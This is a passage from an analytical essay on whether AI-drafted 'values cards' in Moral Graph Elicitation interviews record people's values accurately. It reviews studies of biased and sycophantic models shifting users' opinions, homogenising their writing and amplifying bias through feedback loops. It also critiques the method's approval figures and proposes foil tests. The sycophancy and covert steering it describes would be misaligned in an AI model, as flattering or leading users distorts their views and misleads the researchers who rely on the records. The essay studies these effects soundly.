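| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme in their political opinion | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Writers also came across as more confident, by 7.8 points on average. Those whose own paragraphs had sounded near the bottom of the range for confidence gained about 18 points, and those near the top gained fewer than 3, so the models removed much of the difference in how confident people sounded. All three models shifted readers' impressions in much the same ways. The shifts were smaller, but still present, when the model worked from the participant's full paragraph.

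In the co-writing experiments, GPT-3 pulled everyone towards the same conclusion, whereas these models stated each person's own view more boldly. Röttger and colleagues did not test whether the writers then became more extreme. If people infer their opinions from what they have written, some writers might, particularly those who said the model had expressed their view better than they could.

Williams-Ceci suggested to Dolan that a warning might have to appear alongside the suggestions to work. Röttger and colleagues tested something similar with another 669 writers. Some had to acknowledge a notice, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, before editing the model's paragraph and again before choosing between the two. They edited no more often than people who saw no notice, and their preference for the model's text did not reliably change. Instructing the model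 to preserve the writer's position did not significantly reduce the effect either. These results concern what people approve rather than what they believe, but they make it less likely that better timing alone would make warnings work.

### How far do the results reach?

Both co-writing studies used a strong, deliberate slant, so their effects are probably larger than those of an ordinary assistant in one sitting. But Jakesch and colleagues point out that their results could also understate the effects of everyday use, because their participants used the assistant once and many people write with one every day.

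The topics matter too. Jakesch and colleagues chose social media because people have mixed views on it and are willing to discuss it. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found a shift across four topics, including the death penalty, which is a harder test because many people have held a view on it for years. All of these are public issues on which people can hear arguments from both sides, and it is unclear whether the results carry over to an interview about personal values.

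Some related evidence comes from conversations, where the model replies to a person instead of continuing their text. *Just a few chats with a biased AI* (Petrova, 2025) reports an experiment in which politically biased chatbots swayed people of any party after a few exchanges. People who knew more about AI may have been less affected. If that is true, general knowledge of how these systems work might protect people better than a warning on the screen.

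In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) found that people changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions of GPT-5.4-mini they tested, but the versions differed in how agreeable they were and not in which side they took. One version put accuracy before agreement, while the most sycophantic supported the user even against the facts. Two hundred people each used one version to discuss social media moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics.

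This null result is only weak evidence against the co-writing experiments. A sycophantic model follows the user's opinion, so there is no fixed position for people to move towards. Every participant talked to a model, so the study cannot show whether the conversations changed opinions at all. The sample was also small. Naveed and Fain had about 50 people per version, each discussing three topics, while detecting an effect of *d* = 0.2 reliably takes about 400 people per group if each person gives one answer.

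The evidence that co-writing with a biased model shifts people's beliefs comes mainly from three experiments by overlapping teams. Four of the five researchers on the 2023 study also worked on the 2026 one, and three of those four worked on *Reactive Writers*, which reuses the 2023 data. A replication by independent researchers using current models would add more than another study by the same group.

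How long the change lasts is also unknown, because both studies measured opinions soon after the writing. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their experiment was probably temporary. They later sent participants an explanation of the study and a link to arguments on both sides. 1,469 people went through this material, in a median time of 109 seconds. In the 2026 experiment, telling people about the bias right after they wrote did not undo the shift. If biased scanning is the cause, the link to the other side's arguments may have helped more than the explanation.

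## Would the same happen in a value interview, and in which direction?

The co-writing experiments show that a model with a hidden slant can shift people's opinions on public issues. A drafting model isn't normally instructed to take a side, and answering an interviewer is a different task from writing a post. No published experiment has repeated the co-writing test with values cards, so any estimate has to start from how the tasks differ.

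### How the two tasks differ

| | Co-writing experiments | MGE interview | Likely influence in the interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's instructions | Favour one side | Find out what the person cares about | Less |
| Who speaks first | The writer, though a suggestion may follow within seconds | The participant, with a complete answer | Less |
| Subject | Public issues | Choices from the participant's own life | Less |
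| Chance to object | Ignore or delete a suggestion | Ask for changes to the card | Unclear |
| Model's share of the final text | About a quarter, for the median writer in 2023 | All of it | More |
| Form of the text | A short post or essay | A list of things to attend to | More |

Speaking first protects the participant less than it seems to. She writes her opening message before the model has commented, but that message is often a slogan or a rule, which the interview is meant to get past. Most of the material for the card comes from later answers, which she gives after reading the model's summaries and questions.

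Unlike a writer who ignores a suggestion and still has her own sentence, a participant who rejects a card has nothing to put in its place. She has to explain the fault to the model and hope that the next draft is better, though she may never have put the matter into words before.

Klingefjord and colleagues think values learned through practice should also withstand rousing speeches and social pressure. This is plausible for someone who has often faced the choice in question. But a speaker tries to persuade people to adopt a whole value, while a drafting model may only add a line to a value the person already holds, such as the line about loyalty on the "Religious Adherence" card.

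Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants whose opening answers were ideological felt as well represented as everyone else. A different interviewer might still have led the same people to different cards.

A direct test would randomly assign people to one of two interviewers, one whose summaries lean slightly towards curiosity and one whose summaries lean slightly towards discipline. If attentional policies come from practice, the lean should make little difference to the cards people approve, and the least difference among parents who have had to get a ten-year-old to do homework. Some weeks later, another interviewer could ask the same people what they attend to, without showing them the card. Asking for an example of each line when they approve the card would not be enough, because people in the choice-blindness experiments readily explained answers they had never given.

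### A chatbot that recommends nothing

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, came closest to testing an interviewer without an assigned slant. They asked 200 American adults to advise three strangers whose dilemmas, taken from Reddit, set personal interests against obligations to others. In one, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. After writing each piece of advice, participants filled in a different part of a standard values questionnaire.

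Before writing the second piece of advice, 150 participants discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma. The researchers told the chatbots to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an action or advocate any value.

Compared with the readers, people who had talked to a chatbot shifted towards personal goals and away from social ones by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, depending on the chatbot (*d* = 0.37 to 0.51). This difference had almost disappeared after the third piece of advice, which everyone wrote without AI. In the 2023 co-writing experiment, a deliberately slanted assistant shifted opinions by only about *d* = 0.2, although the two studies measured different things.

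A values card could record a temporary shift of this kind. MGE drafts the card at the end of the conversation, when the shift would probably be largest. The participant's priorities might return to normal within minutes, but the card would stay the same, and a developer might train a model on it.

We can't tell from the experiment whether the chatbots' own leanings caused the shift. The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, and no group spent that time thinking alone or talking to a person. Discussing a stranger's dilemma at length might make the stranger's ambitions more vivid, whoever the discussion is with. Participants also advised other people, whereas people in MGE answer questions about their own lives.

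The conversations also influenced what people wrote. Rahman and colleagues compared each person's advice with the messages that person's chatbot had sent them, and with messages the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma. The advice shared 5 to 7 percentage points more of its vocabulary with the messages from the person's own chatbot. The longest shared sequence averaged fewer than two content words, so people picked up words rather than copying sentences. A model that drafted a card from such answers could treat its own words as the participant's, as may have happened with "align" on the "Religious Adherence" card.

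Participants' ratings of their chatbot did not reliably predict how far their values shifted, so asking people whether they liked or trusted the interviewer would be a poor way to identify those it had influenced.

### Which way does an undirected model lean?

A model can lead people without being instructed to. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) cites work by Kaiyrbekov and colleagues in which using phone interviewers built on language models raised the risk of leading questions. In a value interview, the direction in which the model led people would depend on what it tends to bring up.

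In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied this in ordinary use. They had Claude label the values in 308,210 conversations from one week in February 2025, all of which required some judgment in the reply. Claude most often expressed helpfulness (23% of conversations), professionalism (23%) and transparency (17%). These are qualities of a good assistant, and we can infer little from them about which side Claude would take in a moral dilemma.

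The less common values depended on the subject. Claude disproportionately expressed "healthy boundaries" when giving relationship advice and "human agency" when discussing the ethics of technology. A drafting model might therefore favor different values in interviews about homework than in interviews about abortion. Huang and colleagues studied models that are now old, and they used Claude to label Claude's own replies, which may have made helpfulness look more common than it was.

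Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models' and people's judgments of the same moral dilemmas. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 51,776 judgments in which other users said whether the behaviour was acceptable and why. They rewrote the dilemmas so that models would be less likely to recognise them, then asked ten models for as many judgments of each dilemma as people had given. They then sorted the reasons into 60 values.

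| Value | Share of models' mentions | Share of people's mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 22.3% | 5.5% |
| Care | 12.7% | 3.9% |
| Well-being | 10.9% | 2.2% |
| Respect | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Honesty | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Ten most common values for each group | 81.6% | 35.2% |

Nine of the ten most common values were the same for models and people, but the models relied on them far more heavily. The models also matched people's verdicts worst on the dilemmas that divided people most. On those, the GPT models' share of "acceptable" verdicts differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points, compared with 25 across all dilemmas. MGE's three prompts were deliberately divisive, so they belong with those dilemmas.

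MGE uses one model to draft the cards of hundreds of people. It therefore makes sense to compare one model's repeated answers with the answers of many different people, even though one person asked 30 times would also repeat herself. If autonomy comes up four times as often in the model's answers as in people's, some people may receive a card about autonomy when another value would have fitted better.

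Two cards from the trial look like what such a lean would produce. "Informed Autonomy" was the most common card among participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion. Under "Faith-anchored personal growth", the highest-ranked card on religion, ChatGPT should consider the user's personal relationship with their faith and the importance of their conscience. This centres on the individual's judgment, where many believers would centre on scripture or the church. But women who have faced a decision about abortion have their own good reasons to value autonomy, and American religion has long had a strong individualist strand. We can't tell from the cards alone whether they reflect the model's habits or the participants' values.

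Other evidence points roughly the same way. The model that Yun and colleagues tested also overestimated how much people cared about self-direction and underestimated how much they cared about tradition. But the shift that Rahman and colleagues found came mainly from higher ratings for achievement and power, not self-direction. A reasonable first guess is therefore that models would lean towards the individual and away from tradition and duty, but the studies do not agree on which individual values they favour.

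### Different people, similar wording

A model's phrasing can also make statements more alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about their favourite food, celebrity and festival, and to email their boss asking for leave. About half wrote with suggestions from GPT-4o, which was not told to favour either culture. It always suggested pizza or sushi first for the food, and Christmas first for the festival.

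When writers used the suggestions, the average similarity between an Indian and an American essay on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a measure where 1 means the same meaning. Indians who used the assistant moved closer to the way Americans wrote without it (*d* = 0.22). Americans who used it also moved towards the way Indians wrote, but by less (*d* = 0.12). Each essay appears in many pairs, so these comparisons are less certain than the thousands of pairs suggest.

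Agarwal and colleagues also trained a simple program to guess an author's country. Its accuracy fell from 91% on essays written alone to 84% on essays written with the assistant. On the emails, a small sample of 118 that mentioned no food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. The assistant apparently changed how people wrote as well as what they wrote about.

An Indian participant who worked alone described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family at Diwali and waiting all year for the festival. Another, who wrote with the assistant, also chose Diwali and mentioned lamps and fireworks, but wrote more about family gatherings, gifts, happiness and warmth. GPT-4o adapted its suggestions once a writer had supplied an Indian context. The second participant chose the subject, but the resulting description would suit many other festivals.

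The same could happen to a participant who speaks first in a value interview. She might talk about a duty to her parents that she learned in a particular community and receive a card about family harmony. MGE has so far been tested on this scale only with Americans, and Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't yet know how well it works in countries such as Nigeria or China. But even within one country, the cards could lose differences of religion, class and region.

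One result from the MGE trial may be a sign of this. Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants cards from all three prompts and asked which would be wise to use for the prompt they had chosen. People selected cards from their own prompt 38.2% of the times they saw them, and cards from the other prompts 38.3%. The researchers take this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations. But people would also select cards on homework and abortion equally often if the model had written both in the same general terms. The software also picked cards close to each participant's own value, which would have reduced the differences between the cards.

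### When the model follows the person

A sycophantic drafting model would instead exaggerate whatever the person said first. Suppose Ruth, from the homework case, writes her opening message after a bad day and words it more harshly than she would the next morning. The model praises her firmness, asks for more examples, and then drafts a card about strict obedience. The card describes a value she recognisably holds, but makes it more severe than it is.

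Röttger and colleagues found something similar. Models that wrote paragraphs for people made those people's political opinions seem more extreme. Claude supported the user's values in about 43% of the conversations that Huang and colleagues studied and resisted them in about 5%. In a fifth of the supportive conversations where the user had expressed a value, Claude expressed the same one. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this was sycophancy or an appropriate response. Counting repeated values would not settle the question in a value interview either, because an interviewer has to repeat some of what it hears.

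*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), which has not yet been peer reviewed, tested the effects of sycophancy and slanted content separately. Participants used an AI search tool to look up ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank candidates by preference. The tool gave them information either for or against the system, in either a neutral or a highly sycophantic tone. The slant strongly affected their attitudes, and the tone had a smaller effect of its own. In a value interview, the model's choice of what to bring up may likewise matter more than its flattery, although the participant supplies most of the information there.

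People who had already heard of ranked-choice voting were less affected by both. That fits the argument that experience protects people from suggestion, though knowing about a voting system is very different from living by a value.

An MGE interview gives a sycophantic model more to agree with than the thinking-partner experiment did, because the interview starts with the participant's own view. Rahman and colleagues started every conversation with the same neutral message so that the chatbots would have no initial opinion to agree with.

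### Why a shared lean does not average out

Sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already leaned, so its effects can partly cancel in an average if the sample includes both sides, but a bias that the model has in every interview pushes everyone the same way.

Suppose we could measure how far a values card misstates a person's position on a scale from discipline to curiosity. The error on one person's card is *b* + *e*, where *b* is a bias shared by all the interviews and *e* is an error particular to that person. If the individual errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, their average over *n* people has a standard deviation of 1/√*n*, while *b* stays the same. The table uses *b* = 0.2. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either kind of error for values cards.

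| Number of people | Typical size of the averaged individual errors | Common push |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 500 | 0.045 | 0.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.2 |

With 500 people, individual errors would nearly cancel out in the average, but the push would remain, at more than four times the typical size of the leftover error. Recruiting more people would make the wrong answer look more precise. The usual margin of error would not reveal the push, because it is calculated from differences between people, and a push that is the same for everyone doesn't change those differences.

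MGE counts majorities instead of taking averages, but a push shared by everyone can change a majority too. Suppose people's true positions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and 54% lean towards discipline. A push of 0.2 towards curiosity would produce a 54% majority for curiosity. Few people would have moved far, but a link between the two values could change direction.

Two results from Rahman and colleagues suggest that a common push would be hard to detect. Participants shifted in the same general direction without their priorities becoming detectably more alike, so variety among the cards would not rule out a push. The three companies' chatbots also shifted people in much the same direction, so dividing the interviews among several models might remove less of the error than hoped.

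### What agreement in a moral graph could mean

Klingefjord and colleagues found that values converged across the political spectrum, even on abortion. They argue that this is mainly because many conflicts of values are illusory, with one side stating a slogan instead of a value. Once the interview uncovers what people care about beneath the slogan, the two sides' values turn out to be compatible. If so, the convergence reflects values Americans already held.

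But GPT-4 also interviewed both camps and wrote all their cards and stories. This would produce some convergence even if the two sides had less in common than their cards suggest. Shared values and shared drafting could both have contributed, and the finished graph doesn't show how much each did.

Researchers could first adapt the method that Agarwal and colleagues used to guess an author's country. They could train one program to guess participants' political party from their own interview answers and another to guess it from their cards. If the second did much worse, the drafting must have removed political differences. To find out whether those differences were in slogans or values, the researchers could ask people from both parties to draft cards from the same transcripts without a model. If cards from opposing parties still converged, shared values would be the better explanation.

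A lean could also grow if a developer trained a model on the graph and used it to conduct the next round of interviews. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested such a loop in a much simpler task. Fifty people looked briefly at sets of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on these answers classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

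New participants then judged the faces themselves before seeing the network's answer to each set. At the start, they called 50% of the sets sad. As they saw more of the network's answers, their own first judgments became more biased, and by the last block of trials they called 61% sad. When people took the network's place in the chain, the bias did not grow.

The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate answers with a 3% bias, it reproduced that bias. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it called every set sad, because the bias was the only pattern it could use. Judgments about abortion or discipline are also inconsistent, so a model trained on them might exaggerate a small lean.

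Their experiments mainly tested perceptual and social judgments, and the researchers could check people's responses to the faces against a correct answer. A language model trained on values cards would learn from much richer material than a choice between sad and happy. Participants could also object to a card, whereas the people judging faces could not correct the network. But if a second round of interviews produced more cards about autonomy than the first, researchers would have no correct answer to help them tell whether people had become wiser or the model's lean toward autonomy had grown.

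## What does a high approval rate show?

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman had no correct answer to compare a values card with, so their evidence that the cards are accurate comes mainly from participants' opinions. These were favourable: 89.1% felt well represented, 89% thought their card had a fair position in the moral graph, and 95% felt that a matched card represented them well. The three figures measure different things, and a participant could give any of these answers even if their card was wrong.

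| Agreed | What participants judged | Why someone with a wrong card might agree |
|---|---|---|
| 89.1% | Whether they felt well represented | She liked other values she had voted for |
| 89% | Whether their card's position in the graph was fair | She accepted the result of the vote |
| 95% | Whether a matched card represented them well | She never saw the card it replaced |

### What participants agreed to

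The 89.1% comes from a survey after the trial, with answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Klingefjord and colleagues count a 4 or a 5 as agreement. The question they quote on this subject is "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?" It covers both the values participants submitted and the other people's values they voted on. Participants had been able to edit their own cards until they were satisfied, so a low figure would have been surprising. The number who asked for changes would be better evidence of how closely they read their cards, but the paper does not report it.

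In its 2023 report on the trial, the Meaning Alignment Institute makes the stronger claim that people endorsed the cards even more than their own earlier answers. But it doesn't describe any survey question in which people compared the two.

Participants did not simply agree with everything in the survey. Only 71% said the process had clarified their thinking, so at least 18% felt well represented but did not say this. However, answering different questions differently doesn't show whether they would have distinguished between different cards.

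The 89% figure comes from a question about the finished graph. Participants saw their card beside two neighbours, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and said whether their own card had ended up in a fair position. An appendix to the paper instead describes the 89% as the share of cases in which people whose value had been voted less wise endorsed the winning value ahead of their own.

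Suppose Ruth, the invented participant who thinks a boy must finish what he starts, has a card about reliability, and most people vote that curiosity is wiser. She might call the position fair because the vote was honest, just as a voter can accept an election result and still prefer the losing candidate. She would then count among the 89% under the first description but not the second.

Klingefjord and colleagues rely on the stronger description when they discuss superintelligence. They argue that if participants came to endorse values that others had judged wiser, people might also be able to check the moral reasoning of a system more capable than themselves. Participants' agreement that a card's position is fair is much weaker support for this. The researchers also report no test in which they deliberately put cards in the wrong positions.

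The 95% is the highest of the three, although many of the matched cards came from other people's interviews. Klingefjord and colleagues believe they can raise it to 99%, for example by using the approval data to adjust how the software measures similarity between cards. This could produce better matches, but it could also steer people towards very general cards, because nearly everyone approves those.

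### How many approved cards could be wrong?

Some participants would probably approve any plausible card, since people tend to agree with statements put to them. Let *a* be the share of participants who do this, and suppose that everyone else approves a card only if it fits. If *r* is the share of cards that fit, the approval rate is

approval = *a* + (1 − *a*)*r*

The first term is the share of people who approve anything, and the second is the share who are discerning and whose cards fit. Subtracting *a* from the approval rate and dividing the result by 1 − *a* gives *r*. The table does this for an approval rate of 89%, which would mean 445 approved cards among 500 people.

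| Share who approve anything (*a*) | Share of cards that fit (*r*) | Approved cards that do not fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 55 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 220 |

If *a* were 0.8, nearly half of the approved cards would be wrong, but the survey results would be the same as if all of them were right. If *a* were 0.89, the survey could produce the same results even if none of the cards fit.

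Nobody has measured *a* for values cards. In the clipboard experiment on moral opinions, people accepted about half of the statements that researchers had secretly reversed, which would put *a* near 0.5. People should be more critical of a card because they know a model drafted it, but its faults are probably subtler than a reversal and so harder to notice. It's therefore hard to say whether 0.5 is too high or too low.

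### Showing people the wrong card

Researchers could estimate *a* by showing some people a foil, which is a card from someone else's interview about the same prompt. They would interview everyone in the same way, then randomly choose who sees a foil and who sees their own card. Ruth's foil might be a card about letting children follow their own interests. If no foil fits the person who sees it, only people who would approve any card will approve a foil, so the approval rate for foils equals *a*. If 89% of people approved their own cards and 50% approved foils, *r* would be 0.78.

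That calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **No foil fits by accident.** Broad cards often will. If 20% of foils happened to fit, a foil approval rate of 50% would mean that *a* was only about 0.38, and *r* would rise to 0.82.
- **Foils are as appealing as real cards.** People who would approve any well-written card might still reject a clumsy or irrelevant one. The estimate of *a* would then be too low, and the real cards would look more accurate than they are.
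- **Discerning people make no mistakes.** If they sometimes reject a card that fits, more cards fit than the formula suggests.
- **Cards fit both kinds of people equally often.** Someone who approves anything may also give hasty answers in the interview, which would leave the model less to work with. The true share of fitting cards would then be lower.
- **Participants don't know that some cards are wrong.** If they did, they would probably read more carefully than people in an ordinary interview, so researchers would have to explain the foils afterwards.

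The estimate also becomes less precise as more people approve foils. Suppose 250 people see a foil and half of them approve it. The usual margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, which puts *r* between 0.75 and 0.80 if we treat the 89% as exact. If 80% approve, the margin shrinks to 5 points, but *r* could be from about 0.27 to 0.56. Too few people are then discriminating for us to tell from their answers how good the cards are.

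Yun, Su and Wang ran something close to a foil test, asking participants to rate answers written from random values. They collected ratings rather than approvals, so their results don't give a value for *a*.

Even a perfect foil test would not detect a suggestion effect. If the chatbot had changed Ruth's mind during the interview, the test would correctly show that the card fitted her at the end, but it would not show whether she had held the view at the start.

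### Comparing MGE with pol.is

Klingefjord and colleagues also compared their approval figures with those for pol.is, a platform where people vote on short comments. Huang, Siddarth and Lovitt (2024) had used pol.is to turn public preferences into a set of principles for training a language model. Participants in that project could add their own principles (Anthropic, *Collective Constitutional AI*).

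The MGE researchers ran two exercises on pol.is, each with a representative sample of 300 Americans. One repeated the earlier project, using its first 25 comments and the request "Help us pick rules for our AI chatbot!" The other asked how ChatGPT should respond to the Christian girl considering an abortion, and started with 25 opening messages from the MGE interviews. MGE scored higher on every relevant survey question, including whether people felt their submissions captured what they cared about.

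This result makes it less likely that the MGE figures reflect only a general habit of agreeing with survey questions, since people in the pol.is exercises presumably had the same habit. But people may be more willing to approve a text that a chatbot wrote about them after a long conversation than a process built on strangers' comments. The abortion exercise also used opening messages, the kind of first answer that MGE is designed to get beyond, so its participants started from rough remarks while MGE participants had polished cards. The comparison shows that people were more satisfied with MGE as a whole, but it can't show how much of the difference came from accuracy, because neither process included wrong cards.

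On the forum LessWrong, a reader responding to the announcement *New paper on aligning AI with human values* asked whether the researchers had data on how their results changed when they varied the process. One such variation would be to replace some people's cards with foils, which would change only whether the card came from the person's own answers and keep the conversation, the attention and the polished format the same.

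### Ideological first answers

Klingefjord and colleagues thought that strongly ideological people might find the process dishonest and feel that it was meant to convert them. But these people approved at equally high rates, which suggests that they didn't resent the interview.

Equal approval is weaker evidence that the cards were equally accurate for people who started with a slogan. The model has to move further from a slogan to write a card about attention, so we might expect more mistakes. Suppose the share of fitting cards was 10 percentage points lower in this group. If everyone judged carefully, approval would also be 10 points lower. But if 80% of people approved anything and the rest judged carefully, approval would be only 2 points lower, which is easy to miss. Equal approval could mean that the interview worked equally well for everyone, or that approval hardly depends on whether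 a card fits.

### Cards written for other questions

One task in the trial let participants leave cards out. When they chose which of six cards would be wise to apply to their prompt, they selected about 38% of the cards they saw, whether or not the cards had been written for that prompt.

A rate of 38% means that people selected just over two of the six cards on average. This rules out blanket agreement in that task. If half of the participants had selected everything, the rate would have been at least 50%, so *a* cannot have been higher than about 0.38. But the same people might be less selective about a card describing themselves. People compare and choose more naturally when they see six cards, while a participant who has just finished her interview sees one card and decides whether to object to it. Participants in the task were also judging what would be wise for ChatGPT to consider,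 rather than whether a card expressed their own values.

The nearly identical rates may mean that the values generalise to new situations, as Klingefjord and colleagues believe. But participants might instead have paid little attention to the prompt and picked the two cards with the most attractive wording. That would produce a rate of about 33% for both kinds of card, not far from the observed rates.

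The way the software chose the cards makes the two explanations harder to separate. It first took the 12 cards with the most votes per viewing and the 12 newest, then narrowed the list to the six closest to a participant's own value. Many of the cards from other prompts were therefore already popular.

A clearer test would include cards that plainly don't suit the prompt. Suppose the question about the January 6 weapons had produced a card about naming objects precisely. Few people should think it wise to apply that card to a frightened girl's question about abortion. If participants rejected it but still selected other cards from the weapons question, the values would probably generalise. If they selected it as often as the rest, they were probably not judging whether the cards suited the situation.

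### When people check a researcher's summary

Social scientists who interview people have long had a similar problem in knowing whether their account of what someone meant is right. In *member checking*, they return a transcript, a summary or their findings to participants and ask for corrections. According to *A methodological assessment and reflection on member checking*, many qualitative researchers consider it one of the most powerful ways to make their findings trustworthy.

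In some studies, participants very rarely object to how researchers summarise them. For *Origins and consequences of technology acquirement by independent-living seniors*, researchers interviewed 33 older people in three rounds and sent each of them a summary after every interview. Of the participants, who received up to 99 summaries in total, one felt that the researchers had misinterpreted her. The researchers later visited 25 participants to discuss the interpretations, and all 25 recognised themselves very well in them.

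In *Clinician perspectives on the process of change*, a study of a day programme for adolescents with eating disorders, researchers sent a summary of their results to 12 participants. Ten confirmed it without suggesting changes and two did not reply. Two of the participants were also principal investigators on the study, so some of the approval may have come from people checking their own project.

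These studies don't show how often people object in general, and the summaries may have been good. But unanimous approval from a small group is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks. If one summary in five is wrong, and 80% of people approve any summary while the rest reject only wrong ones, there is still a 36% chance that all 25 people in a group will approve their summaries.

Researchers also disagree about how much member checking achieves. *Member checking* (Birt, 2016) criticises studies that only list the method among their validation techniques. *Optimizing qualitative methods in implementation research* argues that participants are often poorly prepared to judge whether results are accurate, especially if researchers have combined many people's answers and removed the context. An MGE participant is better placed to judge, because her card is supposed to describe only her and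 she sees it straight after the conversation.

An approval rate can also mislead when some people don't respond. For *Global Health as "umbrella term"*, researchers asked 11 interviewees several months after their interviews how far they agreed with each finding, and only seven answered. Counting the other four as satisfied would overstate the agreement. MGE avoids this problem by asking for a response during the interview, but that gives people who want to finish a reason to say yes.

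Participants may also misremember what they said, or have changed their minds since. *Because my brain isn't as active as it should be* reports both concerns about its interviewees, who had a progressive brain condition that affected what they could see. The researchers instead presented their findings to two support groups for the same condition, which broadly agreed that the themes matched their experiences.

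That was a good result for a study of what people with the condition have in common, but for a values card it would suggest that the card was too general.

People can find faults in an account of their own lives when they have more to work with. In *Navigating concurrent public health emergencies*, a study of Indigenous people's experiences in British Columbia, six participants helped to analyse the interviews. They used sticky notes, markers and construction paper to work out how ideas were connected. The exercise confirmed some themes but also led the researchers to revise concepts that didn't match participants' experiences and merge others that overlapped. The group was small, though, and its members put far more effort into the analysis than an MGE participant puts into a card.

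### Predicting answers instead of asking for approval

Researchers can also test a record of someone's values without asking the person to approve it. In *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025), people played a role-playing game about privacy and, a few days later, answered ten yes-or-no questions on the same subject. A language model predicted their answers from the material collected during the game, and the researchers counted how often it was right. They also compared versions of the model that had more or less background material to find out which parts helped.

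Values cards could be tested similarly by having a model or a human reader predict what a participant would pay attention to in a new situation, once using her own card and once using a stranger's. If the stranger's card worked just as well, her own card would contain nothing useful that was specific to her, no matter how strongly she had approved it. The predictions would need to be about attention because two people can attend to the same things and still reach opposite verdicts on abortion.

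Such a test would catch many generic cards, but it would share one weakness with the foil test. If the interview had changed what a participant cared about and the change lasted a few days, her card would still predict her answers well.

The Meaning Alignment Institute also planned to write replies based on the cards and ask participants whether they represented their values as they had meant them. This check still relies on approval, but a reply can expose a problem that is hard to see in a general statement. The woman with the "Religious Adherence" card might have approved a reply to a Christian girl, but the same card also supports encouraging a Buddhist to keep his faith, and she would almost certainly have rejected a reply that did so.

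## Is it a fault if people accept words they would not have found themselves?

It is not a fault in itself if a values card consists almost entirely of words the participant would never have found. Such a card could still pass a foil test and help a reader predict her later answers. Most people have had a friend describe them better than they could have described themselves, perhaps by remarking that they only get angry on other people's behalf. Readers sometimes find a sentence in a novel that describes a feeling they have had for years but never named.

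Someone who can't remember an actor's name can still turn down four wrong suggestions and accept the fifth, so she must have had something to check them against. If people's values are like that half-remembered name, it makes sense for MGE to have a model propose the words and the participant judge them. But the actor had a name before anyone suggested one, and it is less clear that a person's values have definite content before someone puts them into words.

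### Putting a value into words can change it

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman take their first definition of values from Charles Taylor's 1977 essay *What Is Human Agency?* The essay is about *strong evaluation*, in which people judge their own desires as noble or base, admirable or shameful. Taylor contrasts this with a "simple weigher", who chooses by preference alone, as when she picks the dessert she feels like eating. *Strong Evaluations*, a chapter on Taylor's philosophy, says a simple weigher's preferences lack the reflexivity, articulacy and depth of strong evaluations. Klingefjord and colleagues use the distinction when they have the chatbot ask about "meaningful choices", in which the person saw some options as higher or lower than others as well as more or less useful.

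Taylor gives the example of a man struggling with his weight who feels that giving in to cake degrades him, until someone persuades him to see it only as a question of which way of eating brings more satisfaction. Taylor thinks this changes the struggle itself, not just how the man describes it, because his unhappiness with himself depended on how he understood the craving. Taylor makes a related argument about emotions in another essay, *Self-Interpreting Animals*. To feel ashamed is to see something about oneself as shameful, so a person who stops seeing it that way no longer feels the same shame.

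Taylor denies that any words will do, even if words help to make what they describe. He thinks that a person who puts a value into words is trying to be faithful to a sense of what matters that she has so far been unable to express. The man in the example might realise after some weeks that the sum leaves out why he had minded so much. He could then say that he had been fooling himself, even though the new description had changed how he felt. An *articulation*, as Taylor calls such a description, can therefore be wrong about what it describes and still change it.

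### When a machine supplies the words

This account gives no reason to fault people for accepting words from others. In his later book *Sources of the Self*, Taylor argues that people learn from parents, friends and traditions how to say what matters to them, and keep working it out in conversation. In the example of the dieter, too, someone else supplies the new description. A chatbot could do the same, and a good question from it might help a person say something true about themselves for the first time.

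But Taylor gives us a reason to worry about wrong words. Suppose Ruth, from the homework case, approves a card about curiosity that misdescribes her. A wrong record of her height would stay wrong, but if she tries to live by the card for a year, she may come to fit it. A researcher who checked the card then would find it accurate.

Checking words against an unspoken sense of what matters also takes time, and an MGE participant has to judge the card on the spot, after a few minutes of conversation. A friend who describes her has known her for longer and will probably hear about it if the description is wrong. The matching step is even harder to reconcile with Taylor's view, because the software can show a participant a card from someone else's interview, which the model wrote to capture what mattered to that other person.

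MGE also borrows Taylor's idea of an *epistemic gain*, a change of view that corrects an error or omission in the earlier one. People can recognise such a gain by comparing the two views, without appealing to any ultimate moral principle. For example, if Ruth comes to care more about the boy's curiosity because she remembers that he always finishes projects he has chosen himself, she can say what her old view missed, which she couldn't do if she just found the new card more attractive. In the trial, participants judged whether fictional people had made such gains, but the researchers did not ask them to judge their own changes of mind this way.

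### Do people have values ready before anyone asks?

Psychologists came to a similar question through experiments on choice. In one well-known example, people choose between two bets:

- 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, and 1 in 12 of losing 24
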